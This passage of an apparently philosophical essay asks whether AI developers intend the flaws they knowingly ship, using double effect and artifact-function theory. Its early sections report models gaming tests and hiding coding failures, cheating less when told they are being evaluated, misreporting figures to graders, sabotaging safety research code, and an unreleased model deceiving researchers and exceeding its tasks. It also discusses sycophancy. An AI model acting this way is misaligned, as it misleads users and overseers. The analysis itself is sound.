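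OpenAI likewise reported that GPT-5.6 had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, and listed this among the six most important things to know about the new models. Going beyond the user's intent is not the same as reward hacking, but here too the company measured an unwanted tendency, found that it had increased, published the finding and released the models.

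### The newest models

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the system card's main findings. The new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, a model might fail to get part of a program working and then not mention the failure in its report. OpenAI calls this problem "blocker deception" and covers it in a section of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

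Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a report by the technology site The New Stack that OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen cautions that the headline does not identify what Astra was compared with. A doubling also means little without the starting rate, since a rise from 1% to 2% would affect far fewer users than one from 30% to 60%.

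A model may leave out an obstacle through carelessness or a poor sense of what the user needs to know, so the omission is not always reward hacking. But if training rewards reports that sound successful, the two are closely related, because the report gets a good score that the work doesn't deserve. Mowshowitz also reported, ten days after the release, that Astra was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is an observer's judgment after release, so it is evidence about the model more than about what OpenAI knew when it approved the model.

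Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to describing a trade-off in public. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with" and would prioritise this in upcoming releases. He added that the models' intelligence was extraordinary even if using them took a little extra work. People usually talk this way about a drawback they have decided to accept for now. Altman did not mention reward hacking or hidden failures, so his statement shows a general attitude to the models' faults, not a decision about either problem.

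Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as configurations of one model, designed for the hardest technical problems. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that their system card has sections on reward hacking during training and on impossible tasks. Developers use impossible tasks because no honest solution exists, so a model that appears to succeed has usually cheated. A company that runs these tests is looking for reward hacking and will know something about how much remains.

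An outside researcher soon found some. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested the model in "honeypot" environments, which contain a tempting opportunity to cheat. Averaged over the benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. That looked like a large improvement. In one environment where cheating was common, the researcher then added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour:

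| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 behaved much better when an added line told it that someone was measuring its behaviour, but the same line made little difference to its predecessor. The researcher did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It tested only one environment and one added line, which the researcher picked as the most "telling" change from an earlier post. The post also describes Fable misreporting the numbers its solutions used, so graders' correct accusations of cheating at first looked like mistakes.

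If the result holds more widely, it complicates the idea that developers know how flawed their models are. A model may cheat less when it recognises a test than when it works for customers, so a developer could measure a rate of 7% and release a model that cheats 34% of the time. The developer would then have knowingly accepted some of the cheating but not all of it. But developers are aware of this problem, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. A company that knows its measurements may be too low can't treat them as an upper limit on what it has accepted.

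Developers could reduce the remaining reward hacking by spending more or releasing later, so it is a tolerated effect. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour. An environment is a set of tasks and the means of scoring them. Developers have to find the loopholes in each one, and a more capable model can find loopholes they missed.

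Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives reasons for accepting known flaws, and one of its main claims is that "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". The report deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings, so it does not defend everyday flattery or special-casing. But it is a very clear example of knowing acceptance, because Anthropic acknowledges that its models have faults, estimates the harm and judges it small enough to continue.

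### Permission to hack during training

Anthropic has also told models during training that they may reward hack. The reason comes from *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a November 2025 paper by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as making a program exit early with a code that the test software counts as success. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be cheated in these ways.

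The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. The researchers think this happened because the model had learned to associate cheating with being a badly behaved system in general.

They therefore changed the instructions. In one version, they asked the model to reward hack whenever it could, telling it that this would help them understand their environments. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. A milder version, in which they said only that the task was to make the grading script pass, also worked. Anthropic calls this technique inoculation prompting. The company said it had begun using the technique to train Claude, and recommended it as a backstop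 for hacks that get past other safeguards.

In the experiment, the researchers who asked the model to hack intended it to hack. They wanted to study the effects of hacking, so they chose tasks with loopholes and taught the model how to exploit them. If it had never cheated, they would have had to try something else. One could say that this model was for reward hacking, much as a strain of laboratory mouse may be for developing tumours. But it was a research model, so it doesn't support a claim about released models.

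In ordinary training, the permission has a different purpose. Suppose some hacking will get through whatever the developer does, and the wasted training lowers the developer's score by 2. If the model also learns to misbehave more widely, the score falls by another 8 without the permission and by another 1 with it. The total is then −3 with the permission and −10 without it.

Under the test from *The Reasons that Agents Act*, a developer intends an outcome if some alternative would be just as good were it guaranteed to produce the same outcome. If omitting the permission were guaranteed to produce the same amount of hacking, it would still score −10, so the developer does not intend the hacking. If omitting it were guaranteed to keep the wider misbehaviour equally low, it would score −3 and the developer would have no reason to prefer the permission. The developer therefore intends to limit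 the wider misbehaviour.

The verdict would be the same if the permission made hacking somewhat more frequent, because the developer would be accepting the extra hacking as a side effect of making the model better behaved. Only a further fact would change the verdict, such as a plan to collect the hacks and use them to find faulty environments, which is the reason stated in the stronger instruction. A developer with that plan would want at least some hacking to happen during training.

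This doesn't settle whether the finished model hacks when customers use it, because a developer may permit hacking in training and work hard to prevent it in the product. Inoculation prompting does show that the developer expects to miss some hacks and has planned for them. That is strong evidence that the developer knows about the hacking, but the hacking it has accepted is in training, and premise 3 is about released models.

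### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, Reuters reported.

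OpenAI gave up a launch that was only weeks away, even though it had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. The motive may have been partly commercial, since customers have little use for an agent that opens applications without permission. Either way, OpenAI knew about the flaws and did not accept them, at least for release.

OpenAI's decision to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra also affects how we should interpret the launches that went ahead. After the GPT-4o update, the company promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release. If it had never blocked one, we might suspect that it released models with measured flaws without anyone deciding to accept those flaws. The cancellation shows that it could block a release. Seven weeks later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra after finding that the model omitted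 known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did, so it presumably judged this flaw tolerable.

### What the record establishes

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for how its models should behave, contains the instruction "don't be sycophantic" and states that the assistant exists to help users, not to flatter them or always agree with them. This does not prove that OpenAI has never accepted sycophancy, because a company can sincerely hold a rule and still make decisions that conflict with it.

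The Model Spec is better evidence of what OpenAI was trying to make than of what it was willing to release. Even as evidence of intention it is inconclusive, because publishing a rule requires little of a company. Training GPT-5 against sycophancy and withdrawing the April update required more, so they are stronger evidence of OpenAI's intentions. But OpenAI also added a reward signal that favoured agreeable answers, and later brought back a model that it knew to be more sycophantic than its replacement. Someone arguing that OpenAI wanted flattery would need to show that these decisions depended on the flattery itself.

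The releases differ a good deal in how well they fit premise 3:

| Case | What the developer knew | Fit with premise 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before April 2025 | Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, with no test before launch | Poor |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers were uneasy; The New York Times reports that they discussed sycophancy | Weak on OpenAI's account, fairly good on the newspaper's |
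| GPT-4o, restored August 2025 | It was measurably more sycophantic than GPT-5 | Strong |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | It special-cased tests, and mitigations were partial | Strong for the part that remained |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic had tested for reward hacking and expected it to be hard to eliminate | Fairly strong, though the amount is uncertain |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | It omitted known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra | Strong for the omissions, which only resemble reward hacking |
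| GPT-6.1 Astra | It deceived researchers and exceeded its tasks | None, because OpenAI withheld it |

Premise 3 is therefore true of some releases, though the best examples are not the most notorious ones. Critics can't reject the argument from acceptance by claiming that developers were always taken by surprise. But in the strongest cases, the documents that prove the developer knew about the flaw usually also describe attempts to reduce it. They are evidence that the developer put up with the flaw, but premise 2 requires a stronger form of acceptance to establish intention.

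## Side effects that serve the designer's aim

A bulb's warmth does nothing to help it light a room, so it is easy to classify as a side effect. Flattery is harder to classify because it may help a model achieve what its developer wants. Suppose a developer trains a model to give answers that users like, and users like some of those answers partly because the answers flatter them. The developer might say that it wanted users to like the answers and only tolerated the flattery. Philosophers have had trouble explaining how to tell whether this is a fair distinction or a poor excuse.

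### The man stuck in the cave

The standard example of the problem of closeness comes from Philippa Foot, whom Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) quote in *Quinn on Double Effect*. A fat man leading a party of cavers out of a cave gets stuck in the exit. Water is rising behind him, and the others will drown unless they get out. In one version, his head is outside the cave, so he will survive if they leave him alone. The cavers blow him up with a stick of dynamite and afterwards say they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces".

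Foot thought this excuse was ridiculous, but she accepted that it is hard to say how close an effect must be to our aim to count as part of it. The excuse does fairly well on some tests for intention. The cavers need only a clear exit, so if the man somehow survived the explosion, they would be delighted and would not then try to kill him. The causal-model test also supports them if it treats the explosion and the death as separate outcomes. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, describes the general worry that if intentions are this fine-grained, then in nearly every situation people need not intend harm.

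Jonathan Bennett imagined a terror bomber who says he only needs civilians to seem dead until the war ends. Fitzpatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, replies that we should ask how the bomber planned to make them seem dead. He planned to kill them, so their deaths were an earlier step in his plan. The same reply works against a developer that says it only wanted users to be satisfied, but planned to satisfy them by flattering them.

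This reply does not work against the cavers, because they did not blow the man up by killing him. Also, not everyone finds such fine distinctions evasive. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) describes followers of Aquinas who would accept that someone can fire a flame-thrower at an attacker from close range, foreseeing that it will kill him, and intend only to incapacitate him.

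### Proposals for dealing with closeness

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, doesn't need to decide whether the cavers intended the man's death. He asks whether they harmed the man by deliberately involving him in something to further their purpose. They did, because they aimed an explosion at him to clear the exit. Quinn calls this direct agency. A tactical bomber gains nothing from civilians being near the munitions plant, so the bomber harms them through indirect agency. Quinn thinks direct agency is harder to justify because it treats people as if they were available for our purposes, but he doesn't think it is always wrong.

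Fischer and colleagues object with an example in which Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library without Sam listening. Jack falsely tells Sam there is music at the coffeehouse, and Sam sets off to hear it. On the way, a drunk driver kills him. Jack seems to count as a direct agent in Sam's death, because he deliberately got Sam out of the library to further his own purpose and Sam died as a result. But Jack intended nothing worse than a private conversation with Mary.

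Nelkin and Rickless (2014), in *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, defend a version of Quinn's distinction that covers only harm the agent foresees. This excludes Jack, who did not foresee Sam's death. But Fischer and colleagues also consider a Jack who knows that drunk drivers are racing nearby and expects one of them to hit Sam. He is a direct agent even on the restricted version, although Sam's death is as useless to him as the civilians' deaths are to the tactical bomber. Nelkin and Rickless could reasonably answer that this Jack used Sam by moving him out of the way, while the bomber did not use the civilians.

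Neither version does much to support the argument from acceptance. Suppose a developer encourages users to confide in its model to keep them subscribing, and foresees that some will become isolated from their friends. The developer may be a direct agent in their isolation, which would make its conduct harder to justify. But premise 1 is about what a designer intends, and Quinn drew his distinction so that we could apply it without settling whether people intend the harm they cause.

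In Fitzpatrick's view, closeness affects intention when one thing constitutes another. A person who knows this and intends the first can't treat the second as a mere side effect. For example, blowing a man to bits constitutes killing him, rather than setting off some further process that kills him. Similarly, erasing a computer file constitutes erasing the text in it. By contrast, if I need a plank and pull it away while someone is standing on it, my taking it only causes the fall. I can intend to take the plank without intending the injury, though I may still be very much to blame for it.

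Fitzpatrick admits that there are unclear cases between these, but says we can still distinguish the clear ones, just as we can distinguish day from night despite dusk. He also makes an exception for relations that depend on other people's conventions. At some universities, an F in any course might make a student ineligible for financial aid. A professor who knows the rule and thinks it unfair can give a deserved F without intending the loss of aid, because the university made the rule. This exception is hard to apply to language models, since the meanings of words are conventional too. Calling a dull poem brilliant is praise only because of how English speakers use the word "brilliant", but a company could hardly say that English speakers were responsible for the praise.

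Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, describes an eccentric magnate who promises to give billions to famine relief if you go into his zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see. The first mammal you see is the zookeeper, and you shoot him. You know that killing this mammal is killing a human, but you shoot him because he is a mammal, and his being human plays no part in your reasons. Pruss concludes that you intended to kill a mammal but did not intend to kill a human. He still thinks the shooting was wrong, because you accomplished the human's death, meaning that it was part of what fulfilled your plan.

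If Pruss is right, someone can intend one thing without intending another, even when the two are as close as possible in the world. Fitzpatrick's rule would then be better as a rule about what people can't disown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the problem has no clear resolution yet and cites Nelkin and Rickless's 2015 survey of proposals. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the objection may be strongest as a dilemma, which remains unsolved.

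### How flattery can be connected with approval

We can still say a good deal about the developer. Most of the difficulty concerns cases where one effect constitutes another, and flattery and approval are often less closely connected than that. Suppose a user shows a model a dull poem, the model calls it brilliant, and the user likes the answer.

**Flattery may constitute the approval the developer seeks.** The makers of an app for nervous poets might count an answer as well received if it praises the user's poem. When the poem is dull, giving a well-received answer is the same as flattering the poet. The makers might protest that they wanted praise and did not care whether the poet deserved it. On Fitzpatrick's view, they intended the flattery, provided they knew some of the poems would be dull. On Pruss's view, they accomplished the flattery but may have intended only the praise.

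The dispute makes little difference to what the app is for. Its makers intend people to use it to get praise for their poems, so praising poems is one of its functions even on the narrower version of premise 1. The app performs that function when it flatters a bad poet, and would fail to perform it if it gave bad poets honest reviews. Flattery therefore has a good claim to be part of what the app is for, but that is because of what the makers set out to provide.

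**Flattery may cause the approval.** Most developers want people to like their models' answers for whatever reason. If a user reads the word "brilliant", feels pleased and clicks a thumbs-up button, the pleasure and the click are separate events caused by the flattery. Whether the developer intended the flattery depends on how it planned to get the approval. A developer that told its raters to prefer compliments, or experimented to find the most effective amount of praise, was using flattery as a means.

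A developer that rewarded whatever users liked is more like the chief executive in Pruss's example, who tells a subordinate to do whatever it takes to win a contract. The subordinate wins it by bombing a competitor's offices. Pruss says she accomplished the bombing but did not intend it, because her plan left the method open. Pruss says the same even if she knew her subordinate would choose a bomb, as long as this knowledge made no difference to her.

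Pruss's verdict seems too generous to an executive who could have stopped the bombing, but his reason for it is more useful. He holds that knowledge affects what people intend only when it helps to explain what they do. Suppose a developer has a frank model that would be just as useful and cost no more to release, but chooses a flattering one because it knows that flattery will win more approval. Its knowledge helps to explain its choice, so even by Pruss's standard it seems to intend the flattery. If the developer looked only at approval scores and would have been just as happy if wit had raised them, it is much less clear that flattery was part of its plan.

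By Fitzpatrick's account, a developer could intend to reward flattering answers without intending the finished model to flatter. He thinks someone who bombs a whole area to kill one militant can't claim to aim only at the militant, because destroying an area constitutes destroying whatever is in it. Similarly, a developer that rewards every answer users like, knowing that some are flattering, is rewarding flattering answers, and by Fitzpatrick's rule it intends to reward them. But the finished model's flattery is a later result of the training, and Fitzpatrick allows that people can foresee later results without intending them. His example is a woman who cuts an attacker to distract him while she escapes, foreseeing that he will die from the wound.

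Even if the developer intends flattery as a means, it does not follow that the model is for flattering people, any more than a bulb is for heating its filament. Under the ICE theory, flattery could be a function only relative to a plan that relies on it, and a person who asks for help with a tax form has no such plan. The company's plan to keep subscribers may rely on flattery, but counting that plan would bring back the broad version of premise 1.

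**Flattery may merely accompany the approval.** Perhaps users like the model's warm and patient tone, and training it to be warm has also made it too generous about poems. Users would like its answers just as much without the compliments. In that case, training for warmth causes both the approval and the flattery, and the flattery contributes nothing to what the developer wants. It is an ordinary side effect, and the developer's tolerating it doesn't give it a function.

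### What the developer believes about the connection

A developer usually can't tell from a thumbs-up which of these connections holds. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said only that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. The connection may also differ between users. One person may like an answer because it praises a business plan, while another ignores the praise and likes the spreadsheet.

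Intentions depend on what people believe, so the connection the developer has in mind matters more than the actual one. Fitzpatrick's rule applies only if the person knows how the two things are related. If a developer thinks that users like its model's tone, it doesn't intend to please them by flattery, even if the flattery is what pleases them. A developer that adds compliments to win approval does intend the flattery, even if users find the compliments tiresome. People can intend means that don't work, such as rubbing a useless lotion on their heads to grow hair.

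A developer may intend flattery as a means to approval without being sure that the flattery is necessary. Suppose the developer values some of the approval at 5 and counts the flattery's harm as 3, and removing the flattery would take no effort or money. If the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that this approval depends on the flattery, keeping the flattery protects an expected 0.4 × 5 = 2, which is less than the harm, so it should remove the flattery. If it puts the chance at 80%, the expected gain is 4, which is more than the harm, so it has a reason to keep the flattery. A developer that kept the flattery for this reason would intend it as a means.

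If removing the flattery is expensive, a developer may release the model without ever deciding how likely it is that the flattery produces approval. We would learn more about the developer's intentions if we found out that it had tried to measure how much approval the flattery produced, and what it did with the result. A company might measure this to remove the flattery from its training data or to decide how much to keep.

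### Acting because an effect will occur

Developers may also rely on a flaw they never wanted. Suppose a village needs a lighthouse to keep ships off the rocks but can't afford one. The villagers realise that a lighthouse would attract tourists, whose spending would pay for it. They dislike tourists, but they build the lighthouse. They would not have built it if they had expected no tourists, yet it seems wrong to say that they built it in order to attract tourists.

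Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect distinguishes effects we intend and effects we merely foresee from a third kind, effects because of which we act, even though we don't act in order to produce them. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) describes her main example, the Party Case. You want to give a party to have fun, but you won't give it if you will have to clean up alone. You go ahead because you expect your guests to feel indebted to you and therefore help, but you don't give the party in order to make them feel indebted.

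Kamm explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of reason. Your primary reason for giving the party is to have fun. The mess would defeat that reason, but the guests' feeling of indebtedness removes this objection without becoming one of your goals.

In the Boston Review, Kamm describes a common test of intention. Under this test, a doctor who gives morphine to bring about a patient's death intends the death, since the doctor "would not give the morphine" without expecting it. The host in the party example would then intend the guests to feel indebted, because the host would not give the party otherwise. Kamm thinks this shows that the test is inadequate.

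She also rejects the principle that a rational person who intends an end must intend whatever they believe to be a necessary means to it. Suppose you intend to open the wine and know that you need the corkscrew, which someone has left on the dessert tray. You carry in the tray only to bring the dessert, but you can count on having the corkscrew too. Kamm adds that you might even refuse to make the slightest extra effort to fetch one. If she is right, we can't infer that people intend an effect just because their plans depend on it.

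### A firm that needs an unwanted habit

Now suppose a firm wants to offer people a useful assistant. It values the assistant's help at 10, but running the assistant would cost 12. The assistant also flatters users, which the firm dislikes and doesn't know how to prevent. The firm counts the harm from the flattery as 1, but expects the flattery to attract subscriptions worth 5. Releasing the assistant scores 10 − 12 − 1 + 5 = 2, so the firm releases it. Without the flattery, the score would be −2 and the firm wouldn't release it.

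On Kamm's account, the firm can release the model because it will flatter people without releasing it in order to flatter them. Its primary reason is to provide a useful assistant. The running costs would defeat that reason if the flattery didn't bring in subscriptions to cover them. The firm therefore relies on the flattery more than a developer who only tolerates it does, but it still need not aim to flatter.

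This description depends on what the firm's aim is. Liao makes a similar point about Kamm's use of the doctrine in a trolley problem. A trolley is heading towards five people, and you can divert it onto a track that loops back towards them. A man on the loop will stop the trolley, but the impact will kill him. Kamm says your aim is to stop the trolley from hitting the five from the front, and the man's presence only prevents a new danger from behind. Liao finds this implausible, since nobody would care which direction the trolley came from. On Liao's view, your aim is to stop it from hitting the five at all, and you do that by hitting the man.

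Pruss (2022), in *Triple effect, looping trolley and felix culpa*, agrees that preventing a hit from the front is not a worthwhile aim by itself. He thinks the doctrine works better where the original aim is good even if nothing further comes of it, and where the problem is real. The firm's running costs are real. To test its aim, we might ask whether it would release the assistant if the assistant cost nothing to run and earned nothing. A charity probably would. A firm that cared only about profit would have no reason to, so its aim is subscriptions, and flattery that brings them in looks like a means. In a comparable example from Liao, a candidate for a club's board throws a party so that friends will feel indebted and vote for the candidate.

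Kamm supports her account with Bratman's marks of intention. In the trolley case, you don't look for ways to hit the man, and if the trolley is going to jump over him, you need not be willing to give it an extra push. You might divert the trolley and then try to pull him clear. Similarly, the firm could refuse to encourage flattery and keep looking for a way to remove it, even though removing it might force the firm to close the assistant.

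Liao replies that people can intend an effect without showing these marks. At a party, your mortal enemy asks you to pass a tray of nuts, not knowing that it contains some he is deathly allergic to. You hadn't planned to kill him, but you see your chance and pass the tray. You intend to kill him, even though you would not try anything else if he decided not to eat them. A firm could likewise discover a flattering habit in its model by accident, do nothing to strengthen it, and release the model in order to exploit it, so the firm's lack of effort would not prove that it had no such aim.

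But if the firm could remove the flattery for free and refuses because it needs the subscribers, then by the causal-model test it intends the flattery, like the earlier developer that kept sycophancy to retain users. Kamm's doctrine is a much less convincing defence of this choice, because the host in the Party Case only accepts help that the party will produce anyway. The host doesn't turn down a way of giving the same party without making anyone feel indebted.

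Liao also doubts that acting because of an effect is morally much better than acting in order to produce it. Suppose you invite a rich friend to an expensive restaurant because you would enjoy the evening and expect the friend to insist on paying. Even if you didn't arrange the dinner to get a free meal, you are still taking advantage of your friend. The same complaint applies to a firm that relies on revenue from people who enjoy being flattered, whether or not flattery is one of its aims.

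The lighthouse example suggests that relying on an effect does not make it a function. If the tourists stop coming, the villagers may have to close the lighthouse, but it will not be defective. Likewise, if the firm's model becomes frank and subscriptions fall, the firm may be unable to afford the assistant, but the assistant will not be defective. On the narrower version of premise 1, flattery is not a function even if Kamm is wrong and the firm does intend it, because the firm offers the assistant for people to get help from, and flattery only helps pay for it. On the broad version, flattery would be a function if the firm intended it, but attracting tourists would then also be a function of the lighthouse if the villagers intended that.

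## Tolerating an effect and keeping it for a purpose

Makers may decide to leave a flaw alone after they have designed an artifact. The definition that Bamford quotes from Neander allows for such decisions, since an agent can give a thing a function by retaining it for a purpose. Someone defending the argument from acceptance might therefore give up premise 2 and argue instead that, even if nobody intended the model to flatter people, the developer found out that it did and kept it that way.

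### Plants that nobody cut

The clearest example is a garden owner who leaves plants uncut to annoy an allergic neighbour. Artiga holds that the plants then have the function of annoying the neighbour, even though they grew there naturally and the owner has not changed them.

Now suppose the owner knows about the allergy but is too busy to cut the plants. The neighbour sneezes as much as before, and the owner could still prevent it by giving up an afternoon. But it would be strange to say that these plants are for annoying the neighbour, because the owner isn't using them for anything.

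Artiga writes that if the owner knows about the allergy, "not cutting them intentionally" gives the plants their function, and offers the case as an example of "purposefully refraining". A defender of the argument from acceptance might cite the first phrase, because a busy owner who thinks about the plants and decides to do a tax return instead also leaves them uncut intentionally. But that owner's purpose is to finish the tax return, and the sneezing doesn't help with that.

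Another owner might leave the plants alone because they have pretty flowers. This owner keeps the plants for decoration, and the sneezing is still a side effect. Most AI developers are more like this owner than the busy one. They keep a model running because it is useful, and we can infer very little from that about why they tolerate its flattery.

### The path and the hornet

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a path that people unintentionally wear into the ground by walking between their kitchen and their vegetable garden. It does not settle whether noticing the path and approving of it would be enough to make it an artifact, or whether someone would have to maintain it, for example by sweeping away the leaves. We can ask a similar question about the path's function.

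Approval alone doesn't seem enough to give an effect a purpose. A lodger who never goes to the vegetable garden might think the path to it is handy, but that thought doesn't give the path a purpose. Approval matters more if it affects what someone does. If the owner reseeds the lawn but deliberately leaves the path bare so that people can reach the vegetables, the owner has kept it for a purpose, even without ever sweeping it.

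Maintaining the path doesn't give a function to all of its effects, either. Suppose rain runs down it and forms a puddle at the kitchen door. The owner sweeps the path every week because it leads to the vegetables, and puts up with the puddle. Developers likewise spend a lot of money on keeping their models available and repairing them. This work shows that they want the models, but not that they want all of the models' behaviors.

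People can also find a new purpose for an institution they inherit. McLaughlin (2009), in *Intentions and the Functions of Artifacts*, notes that people founded many social institutions intentionally, or now shape and support them for particular purposes. He imagines a society in which public executions display power so openly that the authorities often don't need to use it. A ruler who inherited this custom and kept it for that display would have a purpose that the founders may never have thought of, while a ruler who disliked the custom but wanted to avoid a quarrel with the judges would only be tolerating it. Artiga, who credits McLaughlin with a case similar to the garden, would presumably treat the two rulers differently.

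An effect can explain why someone keeps a thing without being the thing's function. In an example the philosopher Christopher Boorse gave in 1976, a hornet's buzzing frightens a farmer out of killing it. The buzzing explains why the hornet is still there, but frightening the farmer is not what the buzzing is for. Artiga uses the example against the proposal that functions are simply "reasons for existence".

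The buzzing protects the hornet by making it unpleasant to remove. It doesn't benefit the farmer, who wishes the hornet had never arrived. Another farmer might leave the hornet alone because its buzzing keeps children out of a shed full of rat poison. This farmer is using the hornet as a guard and would be sorry if the buzzing stopped.

Software can survive the way the first farmer's hornet does. Programmers may leave ugly old code in place because they fear that removing it will break something else. Creating that risk isn't the code's purpose, even though the risk is why they leave it there.

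### Because of the effect or in spite of it

These cases suggest that an effect gains a function if someone leaves it in place because of something it does for them. It does not gain one if they keep the item in spite of the effect, or if the effect merely makes the item hard to remove. Lawyers also distinguish acting "because of" an effect from acting "in spite of" it, though for different purposes.

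An effect that a maker keeps because of what it does for them is retained, not tolerated. The principle therefore supports the argument from acceptance less than its defender hoped. Evidence that a developer knew about flattery and put up with it shows only that the developer tolerated it. The defender would also need evidence that the developer kept the flattery because it benefited them.

People often have several reasons for leaving something alone. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal all have allergic neighbours, and each values a tidier garden at 4. They differ in how much they value a free afternoon and how much they enjoy annoying their neighbours, but for each of them the two together are worth more than 4, so all three leave their plants uncut.

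| | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a free afternoon | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Value of annoying the neighbour | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| If the neighbour moved away | Leaves the plants (5 > 4) | Cuts them (3 < 4) | Leaves the plants (5 > 4) |
| If a friend offered to cut them | Accepts (2 < 4) | Accepts (2 < 4) | Refuses (5 > 4) |

Ann enjoys the sneezing, but she would keep the plants without it and would not keep them for it alone. Ben keeps his only because he has both reasons, while Cal would keep his for either one. It is therefore reasonable to say that Ben's and Cal's plants are there partly to annoy the neighbour, whereas Ann only enjoys an effect of plants she would have kept anyway.

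We need both questions to sort these people correctly. We would miss Ben, whose enjoyment of the sneezing tipped the balance, if we asked only who would turn down a free remedy, and we would miss Cal if we asked only who would act differently without the neighbour. A developer that would accept a free cure for flattery may still be like Ben, because the subscriptions that flattery brings in may have helped persuade it not to pay for one.

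Artiga's theory can accommodate these differences because objects can meet its conditions to various degrees. Annoying the neighbour could therefore be a more marginal function of Ben's plants than of Cal's.

A person's reasons for keeping an effect may also change. A student might hate the hum of her laptop fan, get used to it, and eventually be unable to sleep without it. If a repair shop then offered to fit a silent fan for free, she would say no. The hum would now have a use for her, though it would still be only noise to other owners of that model.

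A manufacturer may at first tolerate a side effect and later keep it for a purpose. Suppose a vacuum cleaner company considers its motors' roar a nuisance, then discovers that customers assume a loud machine is powerful, and cancels its plans for a quieter motor. From then on it keeps the roar for a purpose, but this doesn't change why it sold the earlier machines, which roared only because quiet motors were expensive. Similarly, if a developer learned in August that its model's flattery was good for business and then dropped a planned fix, that would not show why it had released the model in April.

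### Would losing the effect be a fault?

A laptop fan that runs silently is not broken. The student would be upset if hers went quiet, but she could hardly return it as defective. Her reason for keeping the hum gives it a use, but doesn't make humming a standard the fan has to meet.

Philosophers disagree about whether to call such a failure a malfunction. Artiga says that if someone intends to use an object for an effect and the object fails to produce it, there is "an obvious sense" in which it malfunctions. On this view, Cal's plants would malfunction if they stopped producing pollen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests using "malfunction" only when an artifact fails to perform a proper function. The narrower usage seems better for products. Artiga notes that many warranties cover only damage that occurs in proper use, which would make little sense if any use a customer thought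 of counted as proper.

So an effect that someone keeps for a purpose usually becomes a function only in a weak sense. But suppose the vacuum cleaner company went further and set a minimum loudness, and its inspectors rejected any machine that was too quiet. A quiet machine would then fail to do something the company requires of it. In Bamford's terms, the roar would be part of the design brief, and producing it would plausibly be a proper function.

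If a developer retrained a language model because it had become too honest about bad poems, flattery would be part of the standard the model had to meet. But developers that test for sycophancy normally treat a high sycophancy score as a problem.

This malfunction test may look circular, since we seem to need to know what a thing is for before we can call it faulty. In practice we often have other evidence, such as what the maker repairs, what its inspectors reject and what it promises customers. Complaints are weaker evidence because, if Baker is right that malfunctions are part of the world, people can be mistaken about them. A customer who misses the sugar in an old recipe may be disappointed with the new one even if it isn't defective.

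### What users wanted from GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, thousands of people complained. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts under #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One person wrote that it "brings me comfort and calms me down", and another insisted that the connection between humans and AI was "not a bug" and "not a flaw".

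The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief in public, so the posts don't show how common this attachment was. But it was not confined to English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had found the older model warmer, "like a friend of my heart".

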